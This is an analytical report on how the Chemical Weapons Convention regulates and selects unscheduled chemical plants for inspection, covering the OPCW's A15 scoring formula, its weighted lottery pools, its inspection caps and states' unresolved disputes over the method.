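Many products in this tier are ordinary bulk chemicals, such as methanol, formaldehyde for glues and resins, and urea for fertiliser. A large urea plant can make 500,000 tonnes a year, enough to pass the 200-tonne threshold in less than four hours. When a state declares an OCPF, it gives only a general description of the site's business, such as detergents or polymers.

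The pipes, compressors and reactors of a giant single-product plant suit only one reaction at a particular temperature and pressure, and the plant runs without a break for months. An army that wanted nerve agent would do better with a modest batch plant that makes small lots of many products. The giant plants always exceed the tonnage threshold, but some versatile batch plants make too little to reach it, so tonnage is a poor measure of the capability that the tier is supposed to cover.

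The Secretariat tries to correct for this by giving each OCPF a relevance score, called A15, before it draws sites for inspection. The OPCW treats a score below 10 as low and a score of 100 or more as high. The Secretariat then divides each country's uninspected sites into three equal groups by score. For 2022, the OPCW reported a median score of 55 in the most relevant group, 9 in the middle group and 1 in the least relevant group.

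Half of the middle group scored 9 or less and half of the bottom group scored 1 or less, so at least a third of the uninspected sites had low scores. Only 22% of all inspectable OCPFs had high scores, but that is still nearly a thousand sites, about twice the number of Schedule 2 sites on the whole register. So the tier contains plants worth watching, along with several times as many that probably aren't.

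However, a low score does not prove that a site lacks versatility, because the Secretariat works from the declarations, which contain little detail in this tier. A site with a score of 1 has declared nothing that suggests versatility, but its reactors may be more adaptable than the declaration implies.

### Errors, late declarations and costs

Inspectors mostly find problems with paperwork. After 108 of the 200 industry inspections across all four tiers in 2024, they recommended that the declaration include more information. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, though the OPCW recorded no "uncertainties" in any of them. Three OCPF visits were to sites that were not inspectable but appeared to be because of errors in their declarations. Three is a small number to generalise from, but if the same proportion held across the tier, about 100 sites would be on the inspectable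 list by mistake.

Errors are also common in the higher tiers. In the declarations for 2023, states reported 807 above-threshold transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between countries, and 567 of them showed discrepancies. The Secretariat can detect these errors without an inspection because the exporting and importing countries each report the same shipment. Only one report covers a urea plant's output, so an error there can last until an inspector arrives, which may take decades.

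Some states also declare late. They have 90 days after the end of each year to report that year's activities. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) found that 69 of the 83 states that had declared any activity for 2024 by the end of May 2025 (83%) had done so on time. The Secretariat had also written to eight countries that had declared activities for 2023 but sent no declaration for 2024.

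The share of states that declared on time fell as more declarations came in. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 90 states had declared activities for 2024 by March 2026, and 69 of them (77%) had met the deadline. For 2025, 66 states with something to declare met the deadline, three fewer than the year before.

Some of this lateness is trivial. Belgium missed the deadline for 2024 by one day and Ireland by two. But Kuwait sent its declaration, including its update on OCPFs, on 30 March 2026, almost a year late. The Secretariat drew the sites for its 2022 inspections in early November 2021. If it kept to a similar timetable in 2025, Belgium's delay made no difference to the 2026 draw, but Kuwait's update arrived months too late for it.

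Declaring takes firms little time. The Bureau of Export Administration estimated in 1999 that a declaration for unlisted organic chemicals would take 5.3 hours on average, compared with 7.2 hours for Schedule 2 and 2.5 hours for Schedule 3. The declaration for unlisted chemicals asks for less detail than the one for Schedule 3 but was expected to take about twice as long, probably because a firm must go through its whole product range, decide which compounds count and add them up.

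The Bureau put the total cost of declarations in all tiers at about $378,000 and expected its rules to affect some 2,000 firms, which works out at less than $200 each. The average cost of an inspection was $54,150. Most of the burden on industry therefore comes from inspections, and a long register costs firms little as long as few of them are inspected.

Declarations also create work for governments, which divide it with industry in different ways. Under the US draft rules, firms had to report only what the OPCW needed. According to the Bureau of Export Administration, Canada required much broader reports and left officials to work out which information to forward. The British authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, most of which handle amounts of scheduled chemicals too small for a site declaration but still relevant to the national totals.

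### The case for a broad tier

Defenders of the broad tier argue that a site can be worth listing and visiting even if it looks harmless. The US commentary describes the low threshold for declaring PSF plants as a confidence-building measure. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero uses the same phrase for inspections, which help states show that they are keeping their promises. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supported a return to 241 industry inspections a year, the number the OPCW carried out annually from 2015 to 2019.

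The more ambitious claim is that declaring these plants deters cheating. A government might want to hide a production line for weapons precursors in an ordinary dye factory. If it declares the factory, inspectors may arrive at five days' notice. If it doesn't, any other State Party can ask the Secretariat for the government's list, notice that a known factory is missing and demand an explanation. If the register covered only suspicious plants, the government could leave the factory off without raising questions, because nobody would expect to find it there.

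The part of this argument that relies on inspections is weak at present. If every inspectable OCPF had the same 3% chance of a visit each year, a given site would have about a 27% chance of at least one visit in ten years. The actual chance varies by site because the draw favours more relevant ones. Inspectors took and analysed samples during only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024. A clean record would not show that the system deters cheating, since inspectors would also find no violations if nobody had tried to cheat.

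The listing half is easier to justify. It takes firms a few hours a year, and it gives every government a set of addresses and a basis for asking questions. The lists are useful only to the extent that they are complete and accurate, so errors and late filings should be taken seriously even at sites that nobody suspects.

The claim about confidence is modest and harder to dispute. British sites that make unlisted chemicals have received 93 OPCW inspections since the first in 2003, more than any other type of site in the country. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that all British inspections in 2025 ended without unresolved issues. Such results reassure other countries, although inspecting a versatile batch plant reassures them about more than inspecting a fertiliser works does.

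### What counts as "produced by synthesis"

The size of the tier also depends on the meaning of "synthesis". Part IX counts only unlisted chemicals "produced by synthesis", a term the treaty does not define. States have never settled whether it covers biological processes, such as fermentation by yeast, or "bio-mediated" ones, in which enzymes or cells carry out some of the steps.

A petrochemical plant can make ethanol by reacting ethylene with steam, and a biofuel plant can make the same molecule by fermenting sugar. If each plant makes 50,000 tonnes a year, the petrochemical plant must be on the register under any reading of the rule, but the biofuel plant must be on it only if fermentation counts as synthesis.

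The treaty's definitions seem to favour the broad reading, but the words "by synthesis" support the narrow one, which limits the tier to conventional chemical manufacture. *CWC Treaty* defines production in Article II as the formation of a chemical "through chemical reaction", and fermentation is a series of chemical reactions. The article also covers toxic chemicals whatever their origin or method of production. But if "produced" already includes every kind of reaction, "by synthesis" adds nothing, and lawyers usually assume that drafters meant something by the words they chose.

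There are also practical arguments on both sides. A distillery that makes 640,000 litres of 40% spirits a year produces just over 200 tonnes of ethanol, so the broad reading could fill the register with distilleries, breweries and biofuel plants. Few of them have equipment that would help make sarin, so a state that worries mainly about nerve agents has good reason to leave fermenters out. But biological methods can produce toxins, two of which, ricin and saxitoxin, are on Schedule 1, and this gives a state that worries about toxins some reason to include fermenters. The narrow reading would also let plants drop off the register if they replaced chemical steps with enzymes, even though they still made the same products.

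The Bureau of Export Administration took the narrow view in 1999 and proposed to exempt chemicals made by any biological or bio-mediated process. It said that states may use "national discretion", meaning any reasonable interpretation, until the Conference sets clear rules for an ambiguous requirement, and that its own policy was to choose the least demanding interpretation. Another government could reasonably choose a stricter one, so identical plants in two countries may have different duties, and the number of OCPFs in a country depends partly on how its officials interpret the requirement. A compute register that counted only chips used for "training" would have the same weakness unless its rules defined the word.

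None of this affects what the Convention prohibits. In February 2026, five European governments announced that they had concluded that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, was poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists can also make in a laboratory. The Director-General replied, in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), that a toxic chemical used to kill or harm people is a chemical weapon whatever its origin. The production method can still determine whether a plant appears on the register, and bio-mediated processes were again on the agenda at states' 2024 consultations on industry verification.

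## How does the OPCW select these plants for inspection?

The Technical Secretariat selects OCPFs through a computerized weighted lottery once a year. Paragraph 11 of Part IX, in the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires random selection and lists three factors that should weight it: an equitable geographical distribution of inspections, the information the Secretariat has about each site, and proposals by States Parties.

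The Secretariat doesn't use states' proposals when it selects plants. States were supposed to decide in the treaty's third year how to present these proposals, for example by region, but they have never agreed. The Secretariat therefore weights the draw by geography and information alone, and calls its method interim. The current version has applied to inspections since January 2012, and its formulas are in the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011).

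*Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gülay and Forman, 2015) describes how the yearly draw works. The Secretariat's staff check the declarations, run several rounds of simulations, and correct any faulty data they find. They then freeze the data, and the Director-General runs the program that makes the official selection. The draw for 2022 took place on 5 November 2021, when the latest full year of declared production was 2020. The figures used to select a site can therefore be about two years old when inspectors arrive.

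### The A15 score

A site's A15 score is the product of five factors:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| N | Plants on the site that make unlisted DOCs, including PSF plants | The number of plants |
| M | The site's yearly production | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes; 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for 10,000 tonnes or more |
| G | The product group of the site's main activity | 1, 3 or 7 |
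| P | Whether the site has a PSF plant | 1 if it has none; 7 if it has at least one |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the past 10 years; otherwise the number of years since the last one, divided by 10 |

The product group codes match the UN's classification of traded goods. Pharmaceuticals, pesticides and a group that includes organic sulfur compounds have a G value of 7. Plastics have a value of 3, while alcohols, dyes, soaps and fertilisers have a value of 1.

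A hypothetical methanol producer with one plant, an output of 500,000 tonnes a year, no PSF chemicals and no past inspections scores 1, because every factor is 1. A hypothetical pesticide works has four plants, one of which makes a phosphorus compound, produces 5,000 tonnes a year and has also never been inspected. Its score is 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1 = 1,176.

M is highest for medium-sized output, so the largest producers don't get the highest scores. If the pesticide works expanded from 5,000 to 15,000 tonnes a year, its score would fall by two-thirds, to 392. The OPCW doesn't explain this choice, but it fits the fact that the biggest plants usually run one process and would be hard to convert.

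The number of plants (N) has the most influence on the score, because it has no upper limit and the exponent magnifies it. Doubling N multiplies the score by 2.8. A complex with 22 plants that make ordinary bulk chemicals scores at least 103, above the OPCW's cut-off of 100 for a high score. A site with a single plant and no PSF chemicals can't score more than 21, however adaptable its equipment is.

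This is a problem because N is one of the less reliable figures in a declaration. Part IX requires only the "approximate" number of plants, and firms often have trouble deciding where one plant ends and the next begins. If the owner of the pesticide works counted its four plants as four units of a single plant, the site's score would drop from 1,176 to 147.

A small site can still score high. Millbrook, the hypothetical factory from the discussion of thresholds, has two plants making unlisted chemicals and a total output of 340 tonnes after splitting its pesticide process between two buildings. Its score is 2.83 × 1 × 7 × 7 × 1, or about 139, far above the score of a methanol plant with more than a thousand times its output.

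The A15 score replaced the A14 score, which the Secretariat developed in 2000. Only the G values changed, because the Secretariat regrouped the products to make scores better match what inspectors had found at the sites. It used only information that states already declared, since the recommendation behind the revision was to improve targeting without any extra reporting. The formula therefore uses the number of plants, the product group and the presence of PSF chemicals as rough proxies for versatility.

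### Four pools

A site's score affects its chance of selection mainly by determining which pool it enters. The top third of each state's uninspected sites goes into pool A, the middle third into pool B and the bottom third into pool C. The Secretariat then merges the groups from all states, so each of these pools is worldwide. Sites that have already been inspected go into pool D, whatever their score.

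The Secretariat first sets aside a share of the year's inspections for repeat visits to plants drawn from pool D. It then assigns 85% of the remaining inspections to pool A, 10% to pool B and 5% to pool C. The OPCW describes this split as a balance between targeting and deterrence. If the Secretariat drew only from pool A, the owner of a low-scoring site would know that the site would never be inspected.

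Repeat visits made up 5% of OCPF inspections until 2011, and the OPCW reports that their share reached 15% in 2013 and 20% in 2014. From 2014 to 2019 the Secretariat inspected 169 OCPFs a year, which at 20% meant 34 repeat visits and 135 first visits.

The OPCW's *Report on the Results of the Implementation of Policy Guidelines* (2019) makes it possible to estimate the odds in each pool. When the Secretariat drew the sites for 2018, 2,481 of the 4,126 inspectable OCPFs had never had an inspection and 1,645 had. If the first three pools were equal in size, the average chances were as follows:

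| Pool | Sites | Inspections in 2018 | Average chance that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (top third of uninspected sites) | about 827 | about 115 | 14% |
| B (middle third) | about 827 | about 13 | 1.6% |
| C (bottom third) | about 827 | about 7 | 0.8% |
| D (inspected before) | 1,645 | 34 | 2.1% |

Inspectors were about 17 times as likely to visit a given site in pool A as one in pool C. They were also more likely to return to a site they had already inspected than to make a first visit to a site in pool B or C.

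The thirds are relative to each country, so a site with a low score enters pool A if most of its country's other uninspected sites score even lower. Pool A therefore isn't a list of the world's most relevant sites. According to the OPCW, 14% of the sites in pool A in the draw for 2022 scored below 10, and only 37% scored 100 or more.

If a state has only one uninspected site, the rounding rules put that site in pool B, whether it is a methanol plant that scores 1 or a pesticide works that scores 1,176. The Secretariat rounds the size of a state's top group to the nearest whole number, the middle group up and the bottom group down. With only one site, the top group gets a third of a site, which rounds to zero.

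### How the draw weighs large and small states

Within each pool, the Secretariat first works out each state's chance of selection and then divides that chance among the state's sites. It uses two kinds of points:

- Geographical points = 1 + half the square root of the number of the state's sites in the pool.
- Technical points = 1 + half the square root of the sum of those sites' A15 scores.

The Secretariat calculates a state's chance of being selected in a single draw by averaging its shares of all states' geographical and technical points.

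Because of the square roots, states with more sites receive more inspections, but not in proportion to the number of sites. A state with 4 sites in the pool has 1 + 2/2 = 2 geographical points, and a state with 400 sites has 1 + 20/2 = 11, which is only 5.5 times as many points for 100 times as many sites. Each state's points are divided equally among its sites, so a site has 0.5 points in the smaller state and 0.0275 in the larger one. On this half of the formula, a site in the smaller state is about 18 times as likely to be drawn.

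The square root is a compromise. If a country's chance of selection rose in proportion to its number of sites, a handful of countries would receive nearly all the inspections. If every country had the same chance, inspectors would keep returning to those with one or two plants. The square root is also the main way the method applies the treaty's phrase "equitable geographical distribution".

The technical half works differently inside a state, because each site receives a part of the state's technical chance in proportion to its score. The full formula for one site in one draw is:

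Chance = ½ × (state's geographical chance ÷ number of its sites + state's technical chance × site's score ÷ sum of its sites' scores)

Suppose only two states have sites in pool A. The small state has 4 sites, each with a score of 9. The large state has 400 sites with an average score of 100, including the pesticide works that scores 1,176.

| Site | Score | Chance from geography | Chance from score | Total chance per draw |
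|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any site in the small state | 9 | 1.92% | 0.48% | 2.40% |
| An average site in the large state | 100 | 0.11% | 0.12% | 0.23% |
| The pesticide works in the large state | 1,176 | 0.11% | 1.41% | 1.52% |

Within the large state, the pesticide works' higher score makes it nearly seven times as likely to be drawn as an average site. But every site in the small state is more likely to be drawn than the pesticide works, even though each of their scores is less than a hundredth as high.

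### Why the score matters little within a pool

The Secretariat likewise reported after the 2019 inspections that the score had little or no effect on which sites were selected from a given pool, and it reported the same for 2021 and 2022. The table shows its figures for pool A, which supplies roughly 70% of all OCPF inspections.

| Score | Share of pool A, 2019 | Share of inspections from pool A, 2019 | Share of pool A, 2022 | Share of planned inspections from pool A, 2022 |
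|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 8% | 17.7% | 14% | 25% |
| 10 to 99 | 57% | 47.8% | 49% | 33% |
| 100 or more | 35% | 34.5% | 37% | 42% |

The OPCW selected low-scoring sites disproportionately often in both years. In 2022, their share of the selections was nearly twice their share of all sites, while high-scoring sites were only slightly overrepresented.

The formula explains most of this. Half of each site's chance of selection depends only on geography. The other half depends on the site's score, but the square root weakens the effect of scores between countries. Quadrupling the score of every site in a country would at most double that country's technical points, and each site's share of them would stay the same. High-scoring sites in a country with many of them therefore compete mostly with each other, while a site with a mediocre score in a country with few sites has little competition.

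The same arithmetic weakens factor A, which is meant to make a site less likely to be inspected again soon. For example, a methanol plant might be its country's only site in pool D. Ten years after an inspection, the plant's score is 1, which gives the country 1.5 technical points. One year after an inspection, the score is 0.1, which gives the country 1.16 technical points. The country's geographical points are the same in both cases, so a 90% lower score reduces the plant's chance of selection by much less than a quarter.

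Some states complained that inspectors were returning to the same sites too often. The Secretariat adjusted the selection method in 2019, and the OPCW reports that the average gap between visits to the same site has been significantly longer in inspection plans since 2020. The change made quick returns less likely but did not rule them out.

The Secretariat also saw the score's weak effect as a fault. In its report on 2019, the OPCW concluded that the method only "partially" achieved its goals, recommended improvements, and said that the probability calculation "should be optimised" to favour the most relevant sites in each pool. In its reports on 2021 and 2022, the OPCW made the same finding about the score but concluded that the method achieves its goals. The figures for pool A hardly justify this more favourable conclusion, since low-scoring sites were still over-represented.

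### Caps and mixed sites

After the draw, Part IX limits the number of inspections. No site may receive more than two OCPF inspections a year. A state's combined annual limit for Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections is three plus 5% of the sites it has declared in those two tiers, up to a maximum of 20.

A state with 20 such sites can therefore receive up to 4 inspections a year, and a state with 100 can receive up to 8. The formula gives 20 inspections at 340 sites, and the limit stays at 20 for states with more sites. Without the ceiling, a state with 1,000 sites could receive up to 53.

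If the draw gives a state more inspections than its limit allows, the Secretariat passes the surplus to other states in the order of the draw. In the OPCW's figures for 2022, the correlation between the number of inspectable sites in a state and the number selected there fell from 0.98 to 0.89 after the Secretariat applied the limits (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The Asian group had 59% of the inspectable sites and was due to receive 51% of the inspections, while Eastern Europe had 4% of the sites and was due to receive 8%.

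The OPCW's report on 2013 also found that the limits had moved some inspections to sites with lower scores. Once a country reaches its limit, the remaining inspections have to go elsewhere, even though the country may still have many high-scoring sites in pool A.

A separate rule covers mixed sites, which belong to more than one tier. According to Gülay and Forman, if inspectors have visited a mixed site under another tier's rules, the Secretariat treats it as already inspected when it draws OCPFs. The rule is meant to avoid sending a second team to a recently inspected site. The site can still be selected, but only through pool D.

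Suppose Millbrook's thiodiglycol output rises above 10 tonnes and the OPCW does a Schedule 2 inspection there. Millbrook would then leave the pools for uninspected OCPFs, although no one has inspected it as an OCPF. If it had been in pool A, its chance of an OCPF inspection would fall from 14% to about 2%, based on the average odds for 2018. The rule reduces the work for inspectors and the burden on the firm, but a Schedule 2 inspection focuses on the plant that handles the scheduled chemical, so the inspectors may not have looked closely at the pesticide line.

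### The 2011 policy guidelines

In October 2011, a month after the Director-General published the current method, the Executive Council adopted four guidelines on the number of industry inspections. They apply to all the tiers, and the Council asked the Secretariat to take them into account "in a balanced manner". The OPCW's *Report on the Results of the Implementation of Policy Guidelines* (2022) gives their wording, which in short is:

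1. The number of inspections for each Schedule should stay fairly stable, with fewer first visits to Schedule 3 sites.
2. Sites that have never had an inspection should have priority.
3. No state should go more than about eight years between inspections.
4. At least 50% of the states with inspectable sites, and if possible 60%, should receive an inspection each year.

The Secretariat had a growing backlog of Schedule 2 sites due for inspection, so the 2021 budget raised the number of Schedule 2 inspections from 42 to 49 and cut OCPF inspections from 169 to 162. The OPCW still counted the guideline on stable numbers as met.

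It also counts the priority for uninspected sites as met, which is true on average. In 2018 an uninspected OCPF had a 5.4% chance of inspection, compared with 2.1% for a previously inspected one. But nearly all of that advantage went to pool A. Two-thirds of uninspected sites were in pools B and C, which had no priority over pool D.

The Secretariat did not meet the eight-year guideline in any of the first ten years. Two states had gone about eight years without an inspection at the end of 2012, and eight states had at the end of 2021. Most of these states have only one or two OCPFs. The OPCW's *Report on the Results of the Implementation of Policy Guidelines* (2013) explains that the guideline is difficult to meet because, once inspectors have visited a state's only site, the state can receive another inspection only through pool D. In simulations with 14 repeat visits a year, as in 2012,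 the longest wait for such a state was about 15 years.

The Secretariat raised the number of repeat visits to 34 a year partly for this reason, but the number of neglected states kept rising until 2018. A lottery can't guarantee a maximum wait in any case. If a state had a one-in-eight chance of an inspection each year, its average wait would be eight years, but it would have a 34% chance of going eight years without one. Guaranteeing a maximum would require a rule that automatically selects any state that has waited too long, which is hard to add because the treaty requires random selection.

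The target of 50% of states has been easier to reach. The share was 54% in 2012 and 2018, 52% in 2019, and 53% in the plan for 2022. The number of states that received OCPF inspections fell from 47 in 2016 to 37 in 2019. The Secretariat's changes to the method in 2019 raised the number to 46 in the plan for 2020. The OPCW warned that the improvement probably wouldn't last, and the plan for 2021 covered only 40 states.

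These guidelines conflict with the scoring system. Visiting more states, and each of them more often, means sending inspectors back to small countries with a single plant. Most of the uninspected sites with high scores, however, are in the few countries that still have hundreds of sites left to inspect. With a fixed number of inspections, the Secretariat can inspect fewer of those sites if it makes more return visits to small countries.

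### How well the method targets relevant sites

When the OPCW introduced the method, it forecast that 54% of OCPF inspections would go to sites scoring 100 or more. The earlier method had sent about a third of inspections to high-scoring sites, but it used the A14 score, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. In 2012, the first year, the share was 50%, which the OPCW reasonably described as a significant improvement.

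The share then fell to 26% by 2018. It recovered to 40% in the plan for 2022, but by then high-scoring sites also made up more of the list. The last column of the table divides their share of inspections by their share of sites. A value of 1 would mean that the method didn't favour them.

| Year | Share of inspections at high-scoring sites | Share of inspectable sites with high scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
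| 2014 | 47% | 17% | 2.8 |
| 2016 | 40% | 16% | 2.5 |
| 2017 | 37% | 16% | 2.3 |
| 2018 | 26% | 16% | 1.6 |
| 2019 | 31% | 16% | 1.9 |
| 2021 (plan) | 37% | 22% | 1.7 |
| 2022 (plan) | 40% | 22% | 1.8 |

On this measure, targeting weakened considerably after 2014 and had barely recovered by 2022. The 40% in the 2022 plan matches the result for 2016, but it was easier to achieve. Even so, a high-scoring site in 2022 was about 2.4 times as likely to be on the inspection plan as any other site.

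The figures for 2021 and 2022 show which sites the lottery picked, not which sites inspectors visited. The OPCW reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic the Secretariat carried out only 55 of 169 planned OCPF inspections in 2020 and 38 of 162 in 2021, so it assessed the selection method using the full plans.

The OPCW's report on 2017 attributes the decline to inspectors visiting many of the high-scoring sites in pool A each year. Those sites then move to pool D, so fewer are left for the next draw. Simulations with newer data had already lowered the forecast from 54% to 40% by the time of the OPCW's report on 2016. The larger share for repeat visits probably also contributed to the decline, since the Secretariat doesn't sort pool D by score.

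The scoring method may also explain part of the decline. Factor A cuts a site's score by 90% in the year after an inspection, so a site that scored 147 before a visit scores about 15 when it next enters the draw. It no longer counts as high-scoring, so a repeat visit lowers the measured share even though the plant hasn't changed.

A fall in the share of high-scoring sites isn't necessarily a failure, because inspectors should move on to other sites once they have visited most of the relevant ones. But in the plan for 2022, 37% of the uninspected sites in pool A still had high scores, so relevant sites had not run out. The limits on large states are one reason inspectors had not reached them.

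The OPCW's March 2023 report on the 2022 plan appears to be the most recent public assessment, and it contradicts itself about the results. In paragraph 17, the OPCW states that the method selected relatively more low-scoring sites and relatively fewer high-scoring ones, but in paragraph 20(e) it states that the method selected relatively fewer low-scoring sites and more medium- and high-scoring ones.

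The chart in the same report supports neither account in full:

| Score | Share of inspectable sites, 2022 | Share of planned inspections, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 28% | 28% |
| 10 to 99 | 50% | 32% |
| 100 or more | 22% | 40% |

Low-scoring sites had exactly their share of the inspections. High-scoring sites had more than their share, and mid-scoring sites had less by the same amount. Paragraph 17 is therefore wrong about both low- and high-scoring sites, and paragraph 20(e) is right only about high-scoring ones.

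Paragraph 17 probably reuses wording from an earlier year. The wording first appeared in the OPCW's report on 2018, when it fairly described a drop in the share of inspections at high-scoring sites, from 37% the year before to 26%. The Secretariat repeated the same sentences in its reports on 2019, 2021 and 2022, although the share was rising again.

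## Why have states not agreed on a permanent selection method?

States have not agreed on a permanent way to select OCPFs for inspection because the treaty requires the selection to take account of states' proposals, and they have never agreed on how to make those proposals. Almost any rule would also shift inspections from one group of countries to another, so some governments always have a reason to object. Meanwhile, the Director-General has set the rules and has called every version since 2007 an interim measure.

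### From equal odds to a weighted draw

OCPF inspections began in 2000 with a two-step draw. According to Gülay and Forman, the Technical Secretariat first drew a country, with equal odds for each, and then a plant site within it. A plant's chance of inspection therefore depended heavily on how many sites its country had. Suppose 60 countries shared 60 inspections a year, so that each could expect one. A plant in a country with two sites would have a 1 in 2 chance of a visit. A plant in a country with 600 sites would have a 1 in 600 chance, which is 300 times lower.

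In May 2007 the Director-General announced a one-step method, which the Secretariat used for inspections from 2008 to 2011. A country's odds of selection rose with the number of its sites and their relevance, under a square-root formula that the Secretariat still applies within each pool. Taken alone, the geographical half of that formula makes a plant in the country with two sites about 39 times as likely to be selected as one in the country with 600.

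According to the OPCW, the Director-General told the Executive Council in September 2007 that the method would apply only until States Parties agreed on a definitive one. Complaints continued at the Conference of States Parties that November. Scoop's *Chemical Weapons Convention (Cwc)*, a US diplomatic cable about the conference, lists dissatisfaction with the selection method as a frequent theme of national speeches. Cuba, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, raised concerns about the selection criteria. The equal-odds draw was still used for that year's inspections, so some speakers may have meant the old method.

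Over the next three years states did agree on the general aim of directing inspections towards more relevant plants. In April 2008 the second Review Conference, a special session that examines how the treaty is working, noted that this was desirable for OCPF inspections. The Executive Council endorsed the same aim for industry inspections twice in early 2010, then appointed two ambassadors, Fauziah Mohamad Taib and Pieter de Savornin Lohman, to lead consultations on the selection method.

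The ambassadors' report of June 2011 recommended that the Director-General improve the interim method by sorting uninspected sites into three pools instead of one and by revising the values for product groups. The Council "noted" the report, a weaker step than approving it, and asked for a yearly account of the results. The Director-General published the new method that September.

States probably accepted this change quickly because it hardly changed each country's inspection burden. The OPCW expected every State Party to receive the same level of inspections as before. The Secretariat ranks each plant only against others in the same country, so the new pools could change which plants were inspected without much changing the number of inspections per country.

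| Inspections | Steps in the draw | Pools | A country's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2007 | Country first, then site | None | Equal for every country |
| 2008 to 2011 | One | One for uninspected sites, one for inspected sites | Rises with the number and relevance of its sites |
| 2012 onwards | One | Three for uninspected sites, one for inspected sites | Essentially as in 2008 to 2011 |

In 2019 the Secretariat lengthened the gap between visits to the same site but kept this structure. In March 2023 the OPCW (2023) still described the method as interim.

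### Whether states may nominate sites

Switzerland and the United States proposed a detailed way to include states' own proposals. US Embassy The Hague's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2004), a cable to Washington, describes a workshop that the US held in February 2004 to explain the plan, because the mathematics had defeated an audience made up mostly of non-technical diplomats. The plan had three parts:

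- Countries with more inspectable sites would receive more inspections, but the largest industries would not be overwhelmed.
- The Secretariat would distribute 100 points among sites, with no more than 5 for any site and 15 for any country. At least seven countries would therefore have to share them.
- Each State Party could distribute 100 points of its own in any way it liked, and the plan would use the average of all the submissions.

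A single government's points could have had a large effect. If 50 states took part and one of them put all its points on one plant, that plant's average would rise by 2 points. An even spread over the roughly 4,000 plants open to inspection at the time would give each plant 0.025 points, one-eightieth as many.

Workshop participants therefore discussed collusion. Suppose five states put all their nomination points on plants in one rival country. Those points would make up half the total if only ten states took part, 20% if 25 did, and 5% if 100 did. To limit this effect, the plan gave nominations their full weight only when at least 25 states submitted them.

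Reaching 25 might have been hard because a small National Authority could not study 4,000 declarations, so the US suggested simple rules for assigning points. A state could give its points to PSF sites in five neighbouring countries, give them to the ten countries with the most OCPFs, or copy the Secretariat's distribution. The US then invited the roughly 45 people in the room to try the system on a form, and 15 returned one. The rule about neighbours would also have sent inspectors to countries whose neighbours distrusted them, and that distrust may have little to do with the chemistry at the sites.

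Three governments objected for different reasons. Italy feared that the process would become political if the Secretariat and other states could allocate points against individual countries. Brazil insisted that any method respect the treaty's rules on confidentiality, an understandable concern if governments studied one another's declarations to choose targets. India questioned why the draw should pick a country first and a plant second, and why geography should count at both stages.

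The case for nominations is partly based on the treaty's wording and partly practical. The Secretariat scores a plant from its declaration, but a government may have other information about it. A suspicious government can ask questions or demand a challenge inspection, though no state has ever demanded one. Nominations would have given it a more discreet option by letting it increase the plant's weight in the selection lottery, and averaging the points could have concealed which government had asked for the visit.

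According to the embassy, nobody at the workshop argued that the method then in use met the treaty's requirements, and some delegates thoroughly disliked it. Three years later, the Director-General introduced a method that resembles the Swiss and American plan without the nominations. It weights countries by their number of sites and uses the Secretariat's information. It also draws plants in a single step, which removed the feature that India had questioned. A fixed formula produces the scores, so no official can add points to a country at will, which partly meets Italy's concern.

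### Whether declarations should contain more detail

The relevance score relies on rough proxies because declarations for unlisted chemicals contain little else. Asking whether a plant runs in batches or continuously would probably distinguish a pesticide works from a urea plant better than counting the plants on the site does. But the co-facilitators recommended better targeting "without the need for States Parties to provide additional information in declarations", and the OPCW reported in 2013 that the new method had achieved this.

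The cost of paperwork is a weak reason for leaving declarations as they are. At the US government's 1999 estimate of $54,150 per inspection, the 137 OCPF inspections of 2024 would have cost industry about $7.4 million, or $1,600 for each declared OCPF. An extra hour of paperwork at every site would cost much less and would help the Secretariat choose the right plants to inspect.

Other drawbacks are harder to quantify. A description of a plant's equipment can show competitors what else the firm could make. National Authorities that already file late or inaccurate declarations would have more to collect and check. Better information would also move some countries up the ranking. A government that reported versatile reactors at a declared dye works, for example, would be providing evidence for more inspections of its own industry.

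The 2011 compromise avoided these problems, but it left the Secretariat unable to distinguish two plants with very different equipment if they filed identical declarations.

### Whether geography or relevance should weigh more

The formula gives geography and relevance equal weight. Part IX names both factors but sets no weights, so the Secretariat chose the equal split. The OPCW's figures for 2012, the first year of the current method, show how inspections were distributed among the regional groups.

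| Regional group | Share of inspectable OCPFs | Share of OCPF inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 58% | 43% |
| Western European and other states | 31% | 42% |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 5% | 7% |
| Eastern European | 4% | 7% |
| African | 1% | 1% |

Per plant, the Western group received about 1.8 times as many inspections as the Asian group. A Western government could object that inspectors visited its plants more often than comparable plants elsewhere, and an Asian government could reply that its group still received the most inspections in total. The OPCW attributes part of the redistribution to the treaty's limits on inspections per country.

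Geographical weighting has a purpose beyond fairness, because the system is supposed to reassure every state about every other and can't do that if inspectors never visit countries with small industries. But a plant's ability to make a nerve agent does not depend on how many other plants its country has, so a state that cares mainly about detecting weapons production has good reason to want relevance to count for more than half of the weighting.

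Chance makes the argument harder to settle. From 2009 to 2012, a country with about 100 plant sites could receive anywhere from one to eight inspections in a year. A government that received eight might suspect a biased formula when it had only been unlucky, and it would need many years of results to tell the difference.

### Whether the fourth tier deserves most of the inspections

The Schedules rank chemicals by risk, yet most inspections go to plants that make no scheduled chemicals. *The Third CWC Review Conference* (2013), a series of daily bulletins by the analyst Richard Guthrie from CWC Review Conference Report, describes a tension between this "hierarchy of risk" and the geographical spread of inspections at other chemical production facilities (OCPFs).

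The 2015 budget provided for 241 industry inspections, 169 of them (70%) at OCPFs. A government that accepts the schedules' ranking of risk could argue that these visits should go to Schedule 2 plants, which work with known precursors. The opposing argument is that states already know what to look for at those plants and inspect them fairly often, and that a government that wanted to cheat would prefer a plant that attracted less attention.

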